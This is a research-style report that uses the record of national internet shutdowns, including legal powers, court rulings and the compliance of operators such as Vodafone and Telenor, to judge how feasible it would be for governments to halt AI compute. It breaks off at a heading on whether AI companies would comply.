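# What national internet shutdowns reveal about the feasibility of halting AI compute

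## What is an internet shutdown, and what would it mean to halt AI compute?

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access, or of particular online services, for a population or an area. Typically, a government orders it and the companies that run the telephone and internet networks carry it out. Governments have done this many hundreds of times since 2016, during wars, protests, elections and even school examinations. AI compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, that companies use to train and run large AI models. It is an open question whether one or more governments could stop that computing in an emergency, or keep it stopped for a longer pause. Internet shutdowns provide some evidence because they also involve a state ordering private companies to switch off a technology that many people depend on. How well that evidence applies to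 AI depends on what a shutdown stops and what a halt to AI would have to stop.

### The forms a shutdown takes

Most people who track shutdowns use the definition of the #KeepItOn coalition, a campaign of more than 366 organisations. The coalition defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption that makes electronic communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a given population or place, often to control the flow of information. "Effectively unusable" covers cases where the network stays up. Feldstein, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts shutdowns on a spectrum from complete blackouts to the blocking of selected platforms.

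In a full blackout, nobody in the area can get online through the ordinary networks. The Tanzanian authorities imposed one nationwide for five days around the October election, according to Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising repression meets global resistance*, the coalition's report on 2025. Iran's 2026 blackout is the longest nationwide shutdown on record, according to Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026). A mobile-only cut leaves fixed lines working. Sudan's authorities imposed one nationwide in July 2025, during part of the exam season. Some shutdowns are much narrower. Russia's digital ministry planned to restrict mobile internet in the daytime inside Moscow's Third Ring Road during two summits, but to keep Wi-Fi, voice calls and a set of exempt websites available, according to Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026).

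Throttling leaves the connection on but makes it too slow to use. Togo's government did this every day from 9 a.m. to midnight between 1 July and 5 September 2025. A government can also block individual services and leave the rest of the internet open. On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms that had not complied with new registration rules. It lifted the ban four days later, after mass protests.

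In *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, Björksten (2022) defines an internet shutdown as interference with systems that people use mainly to communicate with one another. Under this definition, blocking WhatsApp is a shutdown, while blocking Wikipedia or the *New York Times* is censorship. A ban on an AI chatbot would probably not count as a shutdown, because the user is exchanging messages with a machine.

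### How many there have been, and why the totals differ

Rosson and Anthonio count at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar and India account for about half the total. Myanmar had 95, of which the military government imposed 76, and India had 65, its lowest number since 2017. Pakistan was third with 20. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. According to The Wire, an Indian news site, shutdowns affected 28 countries in 2016, and people in 100 countries have now experienced at least one.

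These figures are minimum counts from Access Now, the digital-rights organisation that keeps the coalition's database. India's numbers are comparatively good because courts there require the authorities to publish their shutdown orders. In Myanmar, hundreds of local shutdowns have probably gone undocumented, according to Access Now's *keepiton data methodology*. The most striking gap is in Russia. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* refers to hundreds or thousands of disruptions there in 2025, but the database held only 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities, three of them in Ukraine, while staff worked to verify the rest. With that much uncertainty, the rise from 304 to 313 is very weak evidence of a real increase. It is much harder to dispute that governments in dozens of countries now routinely shut down the internet.

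The other main tracker belongs to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. Its totals are far lower than Access Now's. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* gives 916 events in 61 countries over seven years, while Access Now's totals for the last three of those years add up to 906. Early in 2026, before an overhaul of the data, the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page showed 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025, less than a third of Access Now's figure for 2025.

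Both organisations start from the #KeepItOn definition but count shutdowns differently. Access Now records any attributable disruption of more than an hour and treats a series of linked disruptions as one instance, because it considers them the result of one decision by one authority. It counts a block that lasts for years once per year. It also includes cuts that result from airstrikes, cyberattacks and fuel embargoes. Its 2025 total includes 18 shutdowns that originated outside the affected country. Some resulted from attacks of this kind, and others were ordered by a neighbouring state, as when the Thai authorities told Thai operators to cut off internet service across the border in Cambodia.

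The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* is stricter on most of these points. It counts a blocked service only if the block is national and affects one of the country's ten most used web services. It excludes outages caused by "malicious activity", although the dataset does include a 523-day regional cut in Yemen that began when Houthi forces sabotaged fibre-optic cables. The organisation has also asked for more specific technical data than some of its partners do, so it added some events late and left others out, as it acknowledged in its July release notes (Internet Society, 2026). It now sorts events into three levels: acknowledged by the authorities or an operator, confirmed by network measurements, and unconfirmed.

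Two cases show how much the number of recorded shutdowns depends on the counting rules. In January 2025, TikTok was unavailable in the United States for 14 hours under a federal law. Access Now lists this as the country's first shutdown, whereas *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, lists North America as the only region with none. For school exams, Access Now has the lower count. To prevent cheating, Iraq's authorities cut the internet nationwide 36 times between May and September 2025, and another 16 times in the Kurdistan region alone. Access Now counts these cuts as six shutdowns, one for each exam period, and records 11 exam shutdowns worldwide. The Internet Society, which evidently counts more of the cuts separately, records 59.

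Both units are useful for a comparison with AI. Access Now's count is closer to the number of times authorities decided to cut people off. The Internet Society's exam figures are a better guide to how often operators have had to carry out such a decision.

### What AI compute is

A large AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the computation that produces or improves the weights. Chips repeatedly run the model on vast quantities of text and other data, measure how far the output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

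Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which perform thousands of these operations at once. A large training run connects many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, over fast links within a data centre or between several. Engineers save the weights at intervals, so a run that stops abruptly loses only the work since the last save and can resume from there. Inference needs fewer chips for each copy of a model, and a company can spread copies over many sites. A data centre is a building full of servers, with cooling, a large electricity supply and usually its own backup power.

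Anyone with access to a model's weights file can copy it, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. For an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for download, the number of copies is in practice unknown.

Four parties could act on an order to stop. The model developer decides what to train and which models to offer, and can end one job while everything else keeps running. The cloud provider rents out chips and can close a customer's account or withdraw the machines, though it may not know which model they are running. The data-centre operator controls the building and the power inside it, and often knows even less about the work done there. The electricity supplier can only disconnect the whole site, including any banking or hospital systems it hosts, and backup generators may keep the chips running for a time. One company often fills several of these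 roles. Google, for example, develops models, rents out chips and runs data centres.

Shutdowns also offer a precedent for halting compute through the electricity supplier. In the early months of Syria's uprising, the authorities often cut the power to areas where protests were expected. Björksten suggests that a state might do this because the telecoms company may be a foreign multinational that it does not trust to carry out the order, while the power utility is local or even under direct government control. A government would be in a similar position if a foreign developer's chips were on its territory.

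### Three degrees of halting, and two purposes

"Halting AI" can mean three different things. The mildest is an access suspension, in which users can no longer reach a model, though the chips may keep doing other work, including running the same model for the developer's own use. AI services have gone offline by order before, for example after the June 2026 order to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A workload stop goes further, because the company stops running a given model or training run everywhere under its control. In a power-down, the chips are switched off or have no electricity.

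Which of these would be enough depends on the danger, though none of them destroys the weights. If outsiders are using a model to attack computer networks, access suspension deals with the immediate problem. It does nothing if the worry is a training run producing something more dangerous, or a model acting harmfully inside the company's own systems. The three also differ in how easily an outsider could check them. Anybody can try to log in to a suspended service, and a power-down should show up in a site's electricity use, but an inspector would need to know what the chips are computing to confirm a workload stop.

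A halt could also be meant as an emergency stop or as a pause. An emergency stop would have to take effect within hours and might last only until someone understood the problem. A pause would last months or years, which gives companies and other states time to move chips, build new sites or lobby for exemptions. Internet shutdowns provide much more evidence about short halts than long ones. By Mitchell's figures, 70.8% lasted a day or less and 95.4% were over within 30 days. Shutdowns that last for years often block particular services, which is closer to access suspension than to a power-down.

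Shutdowns and AI halts can be compared on five quantities. In the table below, "leakage" combines residual connectivity (the share of normal connectivity that remains during a shutdown) with circumvention (the ways people get online, or keep computing, despite the order).

| Quantity | In an internet shutdown | In a halt to AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who can order operators to disconnect people, by law or in practice | Who could order a developer, cloud provider, data-centre operator or electricity supplier to stop |
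| Compliance | Whether operators obey, delay or refuse | Whether those four parties would do so |
| Speed | Time from the order to the loss of connection | Time from the order until users lose access, the job ends or the chips go off |
| Leakage | Exempt networks, satellite links, other ways around the cut | Exempt, hidden or foreign chips; copies of weights in other hands |
| Cost | Lost trade and services, harm to people, political damage | Lost AI services and investment, harm to those who rely on them, political damage |

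The comparison is open to serious doubt because a shutdown stops people communicating as soon as the signal goes, but a data centre can keep computing without a connection. A training run that already has its data on site could continue for weeks, and people in the building could keep using a finished model. A government that used only the tools of an internet shutdown against an AI data centre would therefore achieve access suspension and possibly nothing more. The result would also be harder to check. The Internet Society can confirm many shutdowns from outside the country because traffic falls, and it marks them as over when traffic returns to at least 80% of its earlier level. Traffic is much less useful for checking whether chips are running, because a data centre that sends nothing out may be idle or may be training a model at full power.

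## Who can order an internet shutdown?

Officials who tell operators to disconnect people may rely on a statute written for shutdowns, a broad emergency or national-security power, the conditions of an operator's licence, or no clear law. Governments disclose so little that it is often hard to tell which applies. Outside India, they acknowledged only 33% of the protest-related shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio recorded in 2025. Schneier on Security's *How Governments Turn the Internet into a Weapon* (2025) describes major shutdowns that autumn in Afghanistan, Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria. In all but one case, the authorities neither justified nor acknowledged the shutdown.

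### A detailed statute: India

India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the central and state governments suspend telecom services on grounds such as public order and the security of the state. Under the Government of India's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024* (2024), normally only the Union Home Secretary can sign an order for the central government, and only the head of the home department can sign one for a state. If that is not feasible, an authorised officer of at least Joint Secretary rank can sign instead, but the order lapses unless the usual signatory confirms it within 24 hours.

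Whoever signs the order must first consider whether any other reasonable means would work. The order must give reasons, define the area and type of service, and end within 15 days. The government must publish it. A police officer of at least superintendent rank then sends it to a contact each operator has named in advance. A committee of three senior civil servants must meet within five days to decide whether the order was lawful, and can set it aside. No judge sits on the committee, and it does not have to publish its findings. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* found that the draft differed little from the rules already in force.

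Very little of this slows an order down, because an order needs only one signature and is reviewed afterwards. Most shutdowns are so short that they would be over before an Indian committee had to meet. Officials can also extend a shutdown past the 15-day limit, since the limit applies to each order separately and the rules do not restrict renewals. In the state of Manipur, a very long shutdown began in May 2023 under the previous rules. Officials there renewed their orders every five days and copied out the same justification each time, according to *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* by SFLC.in, an Indian legal organisation that campaigns for digital rights.

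### Security powers, licences and orders without a law

Russia's new law has almost none of these conditions. Since March 2026, operators have had to cut mobile or fixed-line internet when the Federal Security Service (FSB) demands it, in cases that the president defines. Meduza's *Russia’s parliament passes law allowing FSB to order communications blocked* (2026) describes how lawmakers widened the power between readings of the bill. They changed FSB "requests" to "demands" and deleted the references to security threats, so the president could define the cases without giving grounds. Igor Lebedev, of the communications ministry, had said that the drafters kept some language vague to "confuse enemies", according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (2026).

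Russia's law on disconnecting communications at the FSB's request came only after the many disruptions of 2025. The Moscow Times cited the journalist Farida Rustamova's report that the FSB's orders rested on a secret decree Putin signed in August. Putin signed the public law on 20 February 2026, according to NUJU's *Russia finally passes a law on disconnecting communications at FSB’s request* (2026), an article from Ukraine's journalists' union. The authorities had presented it as a way to protect operators from liability for outages. If that was its real purpose, it helped the operators more than the FSB.

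Other governments have used general emergency or security laws. Panama's government cut internet and mobile access in Bocas del Toro province during a state of emergency in June 2025, and the disruption lasted nearly two weeks. In Papua New Guinea, the police minister blocked Facebook for two days in March 2025 under a security law aimed at terrorism and cybercrime. The stated reasons were misinformation and pornography.

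Licences give the state another way to control operators. Telecom companies generally need a licence to run a network or use radio spectrum, and it may oblige them to follow instructions from a regulator or the security services. A government can also add new conditions. Chad's authorities abruptly demanded permit fees that had not previously been compulsory, which cut off Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, for three days in two refugee camps that had no other internet provider. In such cases the government needs no shutdown statute, because the operator would break the law by continuing to operate.

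Some shutdown orders cite no law. On 16 February 2025, the superintendent of police in Jamui, in the Indian state of Bihar, suspended internet services to stop rumours spreading on social media. The order cited no legal provision, according to SFLC.in's *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India under the Telecom Act*. Under the 2024 rules, a superintendent can deliver a shutdown order but ranks far too low to issue one. So an official with no apparent power under India's detailed statute could still order a shutdown.

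### What the United States and Britain hold in reserve

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, but wire facilities only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Mobile masts use radio and fibre networks count more naturally as wires, so the president appears able to cut mobile service in a wider range of emergencies, though no court has tested how the section applies to the internet. Franklin Roosevelt used it after the attack on Pearl Harbor to put radio stations under the control of a government board, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

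The United States also has a procedure for cutting mobile service in a limited area, for instance to stop someone detonating a bomb by phone. Officials switched off mobile service in New York's road tunnels after the London bombings of July 2005, and the government and the telecom industry then drew up Standard Operating Procedure 303. State or federal homeland security officials make the request, and a national coordination centre checks it before notifying the mobile companies. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the Department of Homeland Security to keep most of the text secret. No use of the procedure has been publicly confirmed. The best-known American mobile cut took place outside it in August 2011, when the Bay Area Rapid Transit agency turned off its own underground equipment in San Francisco for a few hours to disrupt a planned protest.

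In Britain, section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 lets a minister direct the regulator, Ofcom, to have a provider's service suspended or restricted to protect public safety, public health or national security. No minister is publicly known to have used it to shut down general internet access. Ministers could also make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but Parliament would have to approve them within seven days, and they would lapse after 30. No government has ever made such regulations. Britain probably came closest to a shutdown on the day of the 2005 London bombings, when the City of London Police had the mobile operator O2 restrict its network around Aldgate so that emergency workers could get through.

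Both countries therefore have legal powers that could support a wide shutdown, but there is almost no record of how they would work. Whether any of these powers would cover an AI data centre is a separate legal question.

### How the United States and Lithuania joined the list

Access Now's records begin in 2016, and both countries first appeared in them in 2025. Both entries resulted from measures that targeted foreign-owned platforms and did not use these kinds of emergency power.

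Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it on national-security grounds in January 2025. TikTok and other ByteDance apps went offline on 18 January and came back after Donald Trump, who had not yet taken office, signalled that he would delay enforcement. Once in office, he postponed it repeatedly while negotiations over a sale continued. The shutdown had a firmer legal basis than most orders to suspend a service, but it ended within a day because the incoming president did not want to enforce the law.

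Lithuania's authority to block the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki came from outside the country. The national authorities blocked both networks nationwide on 9 May 2025, in line with a 2014 European Union regulation imposing sanctions on Russia. According to a Novaya Gazeta headline that Rosson and Anthonio cite, the block came almost six months late for some users. The case is a useful precedent for joint action, since a group of states agreed on a rule and a national authority applied it, but it also shows that agreement does not guarantee quick or uniform enforcement.

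### What the courts have decided

Courts have often ruled against shutdowns. The timing of a ruling matters as much as what the court decides, because many shutdowns end before a judge can hear the case. Two of the rulings below come from the Court of Justice of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc.

| Court and date | Shutdown | Holding | Service when the court ruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe High Court, 21 January 2019 | Nationwide, during fuel-price protests that month | The minister who gave the order had no power to do so | Partly back; operators unblocked social media after the ruling |
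| Supreme Court of India, January 2020 (*Anuradha Bhasin*) | Kashmir, from August 2019 | Indefinite suspension is unlawful; governments must publish their orders, which courts can review | Still restricted; 4G returned in February 2021 |
| ECOWAS Court, 25 June 2020 | Togo, September 2017 | The shutdown violated freedom of expression and had no basis in national law | Back for nearly three years |
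| Calcutta High Court, 2022 | West Bengal, during school exams | The court stayed the order as disproportionate | Order still in force |
| ECOWAS Court, 2025 | Senegal, 2023 | The shutdown was unlawful | Back long before |

Only the rulings on Zimbabwe and West Bengal did much to help people who were still cut off. Zimbabwe's government had relied on an interception law whose powers belonged to the president, but the security minister had signed the order. The judge did not decide whether a shutdown ordered by the president would have been lawful, so the government could still try one. In West Bengal, the state government published its order and the review committee's findings only after someone had petitioned the court, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Curtains over Connectivity*. Once the judges could read the documents, they stayed the shutdown. Detailed rules helped here because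 they gave the court specific requirements to check.

The ruling in *Anuradha Bhasin* influenced the law far more than it affected the shutdown that prompted the case. India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects free expression over the internet and that a restriction must be necessary and use the least restrictive means. But it did not order the government to restore service. Human Rights Watch's *India* reports that the 4G cut lasted 550 days in total, about 13 months of which came after the judgment.

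Enforcement has been weak since then. In January 2024 the same court told the government that it had to publish its review orders for Kashmir and could not keep them "in the cupboard", according to Newslaundry's *SC tells govt to publish review panel's orders on J&K internet curbs* (2024). The court later dismissed a petition from the Foundation for Media Professionals to enforce the 2020 guidelines, Scroll.in reported.

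Togo's government also kept restricting the internet after losing in court. The ECOWAS Court had told it to prevent a repeat, but it imposed the daily throttling of summer 2025 and blocked several platforms.

In the latest Indian cases, in July 2026, the Home Ministry issued six orders in seven days cutting mobile internet within about 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi. SFLC.in challenged the orders in the Delhi High Court but withdrew the case on 27 July because the protest had ended and service was back, according to The Pioneer's *Plea against Internet shutdown around Jantar Mantar withdrawn from Delhi HC* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether the orders were lawful.

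On 10 October 2026 the authorities cut mobile internet around another protest, this time within a four-kilometre radius, and a new petition reached the Supreme Court by the next day (Thapliyal, 2026, *PIL In Supreme Court Seeks Scrutiny Of Central Delhi Internet Shutdown*). The court also took up contempt proceedings over the restrictions, which included limits on the metro. The Union Home Secretary, Govind Mohan, apologised unconditionally but defended the measures as necessary for public order (Open Magazine, 2026, *Delhi protest*). The 2024 rules empower the Home Secretary to sign shutdown orders for the central government, and personal liability for contempt might worry an official more than another general ruling would.

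### Is legal authority what holds governments back?

The record suggests that legal authority is not the binding constraint on internet shutdowns. Governments without a clear shutdown law still impose them, and governments with one often do not follow it. Russian authorities cut connections on a very large scale before they had a public statute for it. In Myanmar, both the military government and resistance forces have restricted internet access. India has detailed rules but still had the second-highest number of shutdowns in 2025.

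Clear legal powers also seem to make little difference to how quickly governments issue shutdown orders, though nobody has published a systematic comparison of governments with and without them. Indian officials evidently issue orders quickly despite the paperwork. The ministry extended one of the July orders for Delhi from 4 p.m. on the 23rd to midnight, according to SabrangIndia's *Jantar Mantar Offline*. In December 2025, the Odisha state government issued seven consecutive orders for Malkangiri district, each for between 12 and 36 hours, and published none of them, according to SFLC.in's *Statement on Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), which also covers Indian cases.

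Failure to publish shutdown orders is the best-documented breach of India's rules. Human Rights Watch found that 18 of India's 28 states shut down the internet at least once in roughly the three years after *Anuradha Bhasin*, and that 11 of those 18 did not publish their orders. Article 14's *3-Year-Old Supreme Court Order Restricting Internet Outages Is Ignored In India* reached a similar conclusion based on six states, where officials ignored the ruling or used technicalities to avoid it.

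The 2024 rules have not ended this. In July 2026 the authorities cut landline, mobile and broadband internet across the Doda district of Jammu and Kashmir for more than four days without publishing an order, according to Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Doda, Jammu and Kashmir, India, 17 July 2026* (2026). The same month, operators confirmed receiving a shutdown order for Delhi on the 20th, but at first nobody outside government knew which authority had issued it, as The Wire's *Telecom Companies Confirm Delhi Internet Shutdown Order, Government Yet to Publish It* reported. Without the text, people could not check whether the right official had signed it.

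Other breaches concern the content of the orders. SFLC.in found that officials in Assam, Manipur and Uttar Pradesh were still citing the superseded 2017 rules well into 2025, and that some orders in Assam ran "until further orders" despite the 15-day limit. The 2024 rules contain no penalty for these breaches.

There are two reasons not to conclude that law is irrelevant. First, India recorded its fewest shutdowns in years in 2025, the first full year of the new rules. The rules may have contributed, though this seems unlikely in states where officials were still citing the old ones. Second, and more importantly, a list of shutdowns omits those that a government considered but dropped on legal advice. The American and British powers have hardly been used, perhaps because the law restrains ministers in those countries, or because they have seldom wanted a shutdown or have feared the political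 consequences. The shutdown record does not show which explanation is correct. Bangladesh may eventually provide a better test, because its authorities have moved to outlaw shutdowns altogether. Rosson and Anthonio describe the ban as a proposal, while The Wire reports that it is already in place.

Past shutdowns suggest that a determined government would probably order an emergency stop to AI compute without waiting for a perfect statute, at least if the companies were willing to treat its order as binding. A pause of months or years would be much more exposed to legal challenge. The Indian Supreme Court took about five months to rule on the Kashmir shutdown. Most emergency stops would be over by then, but a long pause would still be in force.

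## Do network operators obey?

Governments usually depend on a network operator's own engineers to carry out a shutdown order. In publicly documented cases, operators nearly always comply, though they often protest and some have softened an order slightly.

### From the ministry to the engineer

The number of companies a government must instruct depends on the layout of the country's network. Where all foreign traffic passes through a national gateway, officials can block it there. Otherwise they must instruct mobile and fixed-line companies individually, as Feldstein explains in *Government Internet Shutdowns Are Changing. How Should Citizens and Democracies Respond?* (2022). On 5 February 2021, Myanmar's communications ministry sent an order to block Twitter and Instagram to every mobile operator, international gateway and internet provider, according to Telenor's *Directive to block social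 media services Twitter and Instagram in Myanmar* (2021).

Governments may give the order in a document or at a meeting. The ministry in Myanmar issued directives that cited the telecommunications law. *Corporate Responsibilities in Times of Civil Unrest* (Marsden, 2011) describes an alleged meeting in Egypt on 23 January 2011, where the security forces told representatives of the mobile companies to suspend service around protests, with a total shutdown to follow later that week. Some companies insist on a written order, which their lawyers can assess.

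Telenor, a Norwegian operator, says that it assesses each order's legal basis, necessity, proportionality and effect on human rights, and how open the company can be about it. Vodafone, a British operator, says that it challenges demands that seem too broad or disproportionate. But Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report 2015* (2015) also says that refusing to comply with a country's laws is "not an option", because the company could lose its licence and its staff could go to prison. An operator can therefore carry out an order that fails its own test. When the Myanmar authorities told Telenor to block Facebook, the company concluded that the order had a basis in national law but was neither necessary nor proportionate. It complied anyway, according to Telenor's *Directive to block social media service* (2021).

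The order then goes to the network operations centre, the control room from which engineers run the network. Vodafone says the managers' priority there is to keep the shutdown controlled, so that they can restore service quickly once the government lifts the order. They first disable the automatic procedures designed to limit the effects of an outage. They cut mobile service in one region by switching off its masts and base stations remotely. Landlines are harder to cut by area. Voice calls and text messages are fairly easy to stop and restart, while mobile data is more complex. Engineers block a single website by adding its address to a list that the company's servers check whenever a customer requests a page.

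Customers may never learn why their service stopped, because the law in many countries forbids operators to reveal that they have received a demand or how they carry out such demands. Telenor was able to redirect customers who tried to open Facebook to a page that attributed the block to an instruction from the Myanmar authorities. Vodafone recommends a similar notice for blocked websites, but it publishes no figures on blocking orders, partly because it sees no consistent way to count them. It says a two-week block on one social network could count as one, 14, about 400 or about four million actions.

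### Vodafone in Egypt, 2011

When mass protests broke out against President Hosni Mubarak in January 2011, Vodafone had more than 28 million subscribers in Egypt and about 6,000 employees there, most of them Egyptian. The company first announced that the authorities had told all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas. It said that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to do so and that "we are obliged to comply", according to RCR Wireless' *Egypt restricts mobile operations*. Vodafone shut down its whole network on Friday 28 January. Voice service returned the next day and data service the following Wednesday.

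*Vodafone in Egypt*, a business-school case study from ESMT Berlin, reports that the penalties for refusing to shut down a network in Egypt included prison for an operator's managers and suspension of its licence. Vodafone also said, in a statement carried by Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011), that the authorities had the technical means to close the network themselves, and that customers would have waited much longer to get service back if the authorities had done so.

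Marsden finds this believable because service came back quickly. That is only modest support, since the date of the return depended mainly on when the government lifted its order, and there is no Egyptian network closed by force to compare with Vodafone's. The legal argument is also hard to check. *How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?*, a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, points out that Vodafone's contract with the state was not public. It lists steps the company could have taken, such as asking for written instructions and reasons, and warning its customers. A legal challenge would probably have been of little use in the time available. A summary of Egyptian law published by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil-society groups, finds almost no judicial oversight of the regulator's powers, though the text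 originally comes from Vodafone's own legal annexe.

The government then made the operators send text messages that it had written. One of them, which an Associated Press reporter received with "Vodafone" as the sender, urged loyal men to confront "traitors and criminals" (Satter, 2011, *Vodafone*). Vodafone protested publicly on 3 February, nearly ten days after the messages began and only after repeated questions from the news agency. By then it had managed to keep its name off the last message, an advertisement for a pro-Mubarak march, and to limit how many people received it. Mobinil, a competitor, made clear to its customers that the messages came from the interior ministry. The operators evidently had some discretion in how they carried out the orders, and might have used more of it.

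When the campaign group Human Rights First asked the Egyptian operators about the blackout afterwards, Vodafone, Noor Group and LINKdotNet replied, but Etisalat and Egypt Telecom did not, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Egypt*.

### Telenor in Myanmar, 2021 to 2022

Telenor was much more open than Vodafone had been, at least for two weeks. After the military seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021, the company published a log of the orders it received, with twelve entries up to 14 February. The first was a "forced" nationwide network shutdown that began and ended on the day of the coup. On 3 February the authorities ordered Telenor to restore mobile data in eight townships in Rakhine and Chin states. Over the next two days they ordered it to block Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

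On 6 February the ministry told all mobile operators to shut down data service nationwide but leave calls and text messages working. It cited fake news, national stability and the public interest. Telenor's *Myanmar authorities orders nationwide shutdown of the data network* (2021) stated that its local subsidiary had to follow local law and that staff safety came first. Data service returned the next day. Between 9 and 14 February the company logged seven more orders, nearly all to block lists of internet addresses.

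The log stopped on 14 February, when Telenor said only that it could no longer disclose the orders. After leaving Myanmar, it explained that it had been warned that further disclosure could have serious consequences for people's safety. Telenor's *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022* adds that the company had been subject to martial law at critical locations. This pressure clearly affected its public statements. When mobile data went off across the country on 15 March, Telenor wrote that the network "became unavailable" and that it had protested to the regulator. It did not write that the authorities had ordered the shutdown until a month later, when the network was still off.

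In July 2021 Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million, more than half of it payable over the following five years. In September Telenor said it was selling because staying would have required it to activate equipment that let the authorities intercept communications, and Norwegian and international sanctions prohibited this. It had still not activated the equipment by February 2022. That month it confirmed that the authorities were refusing to let some of its employees, including a Norwegian citizen, leave the country while the sale awaited approval. The sale went through on 25 March 2022.

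Telenor therefore obeyed the shutdown and blocking orders under protest, but refused the one demand it could not meet without breaking the law at home. A foreign legal duty seems to have strengthened its resistance where its human-rights policy alone did not. Telenor's departure did not reduce the state's control over the network. The company defended the sale on the grounds that its 18 million subscribers would stay connected, but the military could still order the new owner to shut the network down.

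### Do state-owned operators obey more readily?

State ownership might make an operator more likely to obey. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) looked for evidence of this in 33 presidential and parliamentary elections held in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. It recorded whether each country was an autocracy, whether groups outside the government had committed election violence, and whether the state held a majority stake in at least one internet provider. It then looked for combinations of these conditions under which a shutdown always occurred around the vote, or never did.

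| Combination of conditions | Elections | Shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy with a state-owned provider | 6 | 6 |
| No state-owned provider, violent election | 4 | 4 |
| Democracy with a state-owned provider | 14 | 0 |
| No state-owned provider, no significant violence | 9 | 0 |

This is weak evidence that state-owned operators comply more. The study records whether a country had a shutdown, not whether a company obeyed an order. An autocrat who owns a provider may give more orders. The study also counted a country as having a state-owned provider even if the state controlled just one small company among many private ones. Freyburg and Garbe justify this by noting that such companies often run the national backbone that the others rely on.

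The numbers are small, too, and some of the coding is uncertain. Two of the six shutdowns in the top row, in Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea, were hard to distinguish from the constant filtering there. The article's results also list shutdowns in Equatorial Guinea and the Republic of Congo, but its table of raw codes lists them in Ghana and Djibouti instead.

*Destination Unreachable*, a larger study by Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, supports this. It compared government shutdowns with accidental outages in many countries. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, shutdowns were significantly more common where state-owned providers accounted for more than half of a country's internet addresses. Accidental outages were not, so unreliable state-run networks are unlikely to be the explanation. But countries with shutdowns were also far less democratic,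 with a median score of 0.151 on an index of liberal democracy, against 0.465 for countries with neither shutdowns nor major outages. The type of regime may therefore explain both state ownership and shutdowns.

A better test would follow individual companies. *The Elite Networks Project*, from the Berlin research institute WZB, does this by combining ownership records from 49 African countries with data on the use of VPNs, which people use to get around blocks. The aim is to work out which providers blocked access between 2017 and 2021.

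Private companies also carry out shutdowns, and this finding is more relevant to AI. In the Republic of Congo in 2016, all three providers were private. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies from emerging economies or with ties to the ruling elite are more willing to cooperate, and they expect companies from established democracies to be less willing. Garbe, Maerz and Freyburg later argued in *Authoritarian collaboration and repression in the digital age* (2025) that investment from other autocracies lets a dictator expand internet access and still use it for repression. The conduct of Vodafone and Telenor suggests that having a head office in a democracy makes a company more likely to protest and explain itself, but has much less effect on whether it shuts off the network.

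### Why recorded refusals are so rare

Perhaps the clearest case of an operator staying open is Vodafone Uganda during the country's February 2016 election. The government ordered a block on major social media platforms on polling day, and the main providers, including MTN and Airtel, complied. Vodafone Uganda, owned mainly by companies in Britain and the Netherlands, kept working. Freyburg and Garbe take this as a sign that ownership matters, but they do not establish whether the company refused the order, was slow to act on it or never received it. They report no penalty against the company.

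Most other resistance has been partial, as when Mobinil labelled the government's messages, or has concerned something other than the shutdown, as when Telenor refused to activate interception equipment. Operators have also been slow to comply, as when they were late to block Russian social networks for some Lithuanian users, though this may have been poor administration. Campaigners and journalists, rather than operators, have brought the best-known court challenges. Governments have mostly not carried out the threats that companies describe. Vodafone in Egypt and Telenor in Myanmar, for example, kept their licences because they complied. Satellite internet providers may have few staff or installations in a country for the authorities to put pressure on, so the authorities have sometimes seized the terminals instead.

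Nobody has counted refusals, and there have probably been more than the documented cases. Shutdown trackers look for disruptions, so they would detect nothing if every operator quietly talked a ministry out of an order, and they would still record a shutdown if one operator out of five refused. Governments acknowledge few successful orders and have little reason to publicise failed ones. Operators may be unable to speak publicly because of secrecy laws or, as in Myanmar, danger to their staff.

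The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because most of what is known about Vodafone's and Telenor's reasoning comes from their own statements, and both had an interest in appearing to have had no choice. Even so, refusals are probably uncommon, because the many shutdowns on record required widespread obedience.

### Would AI companies behave the same way?

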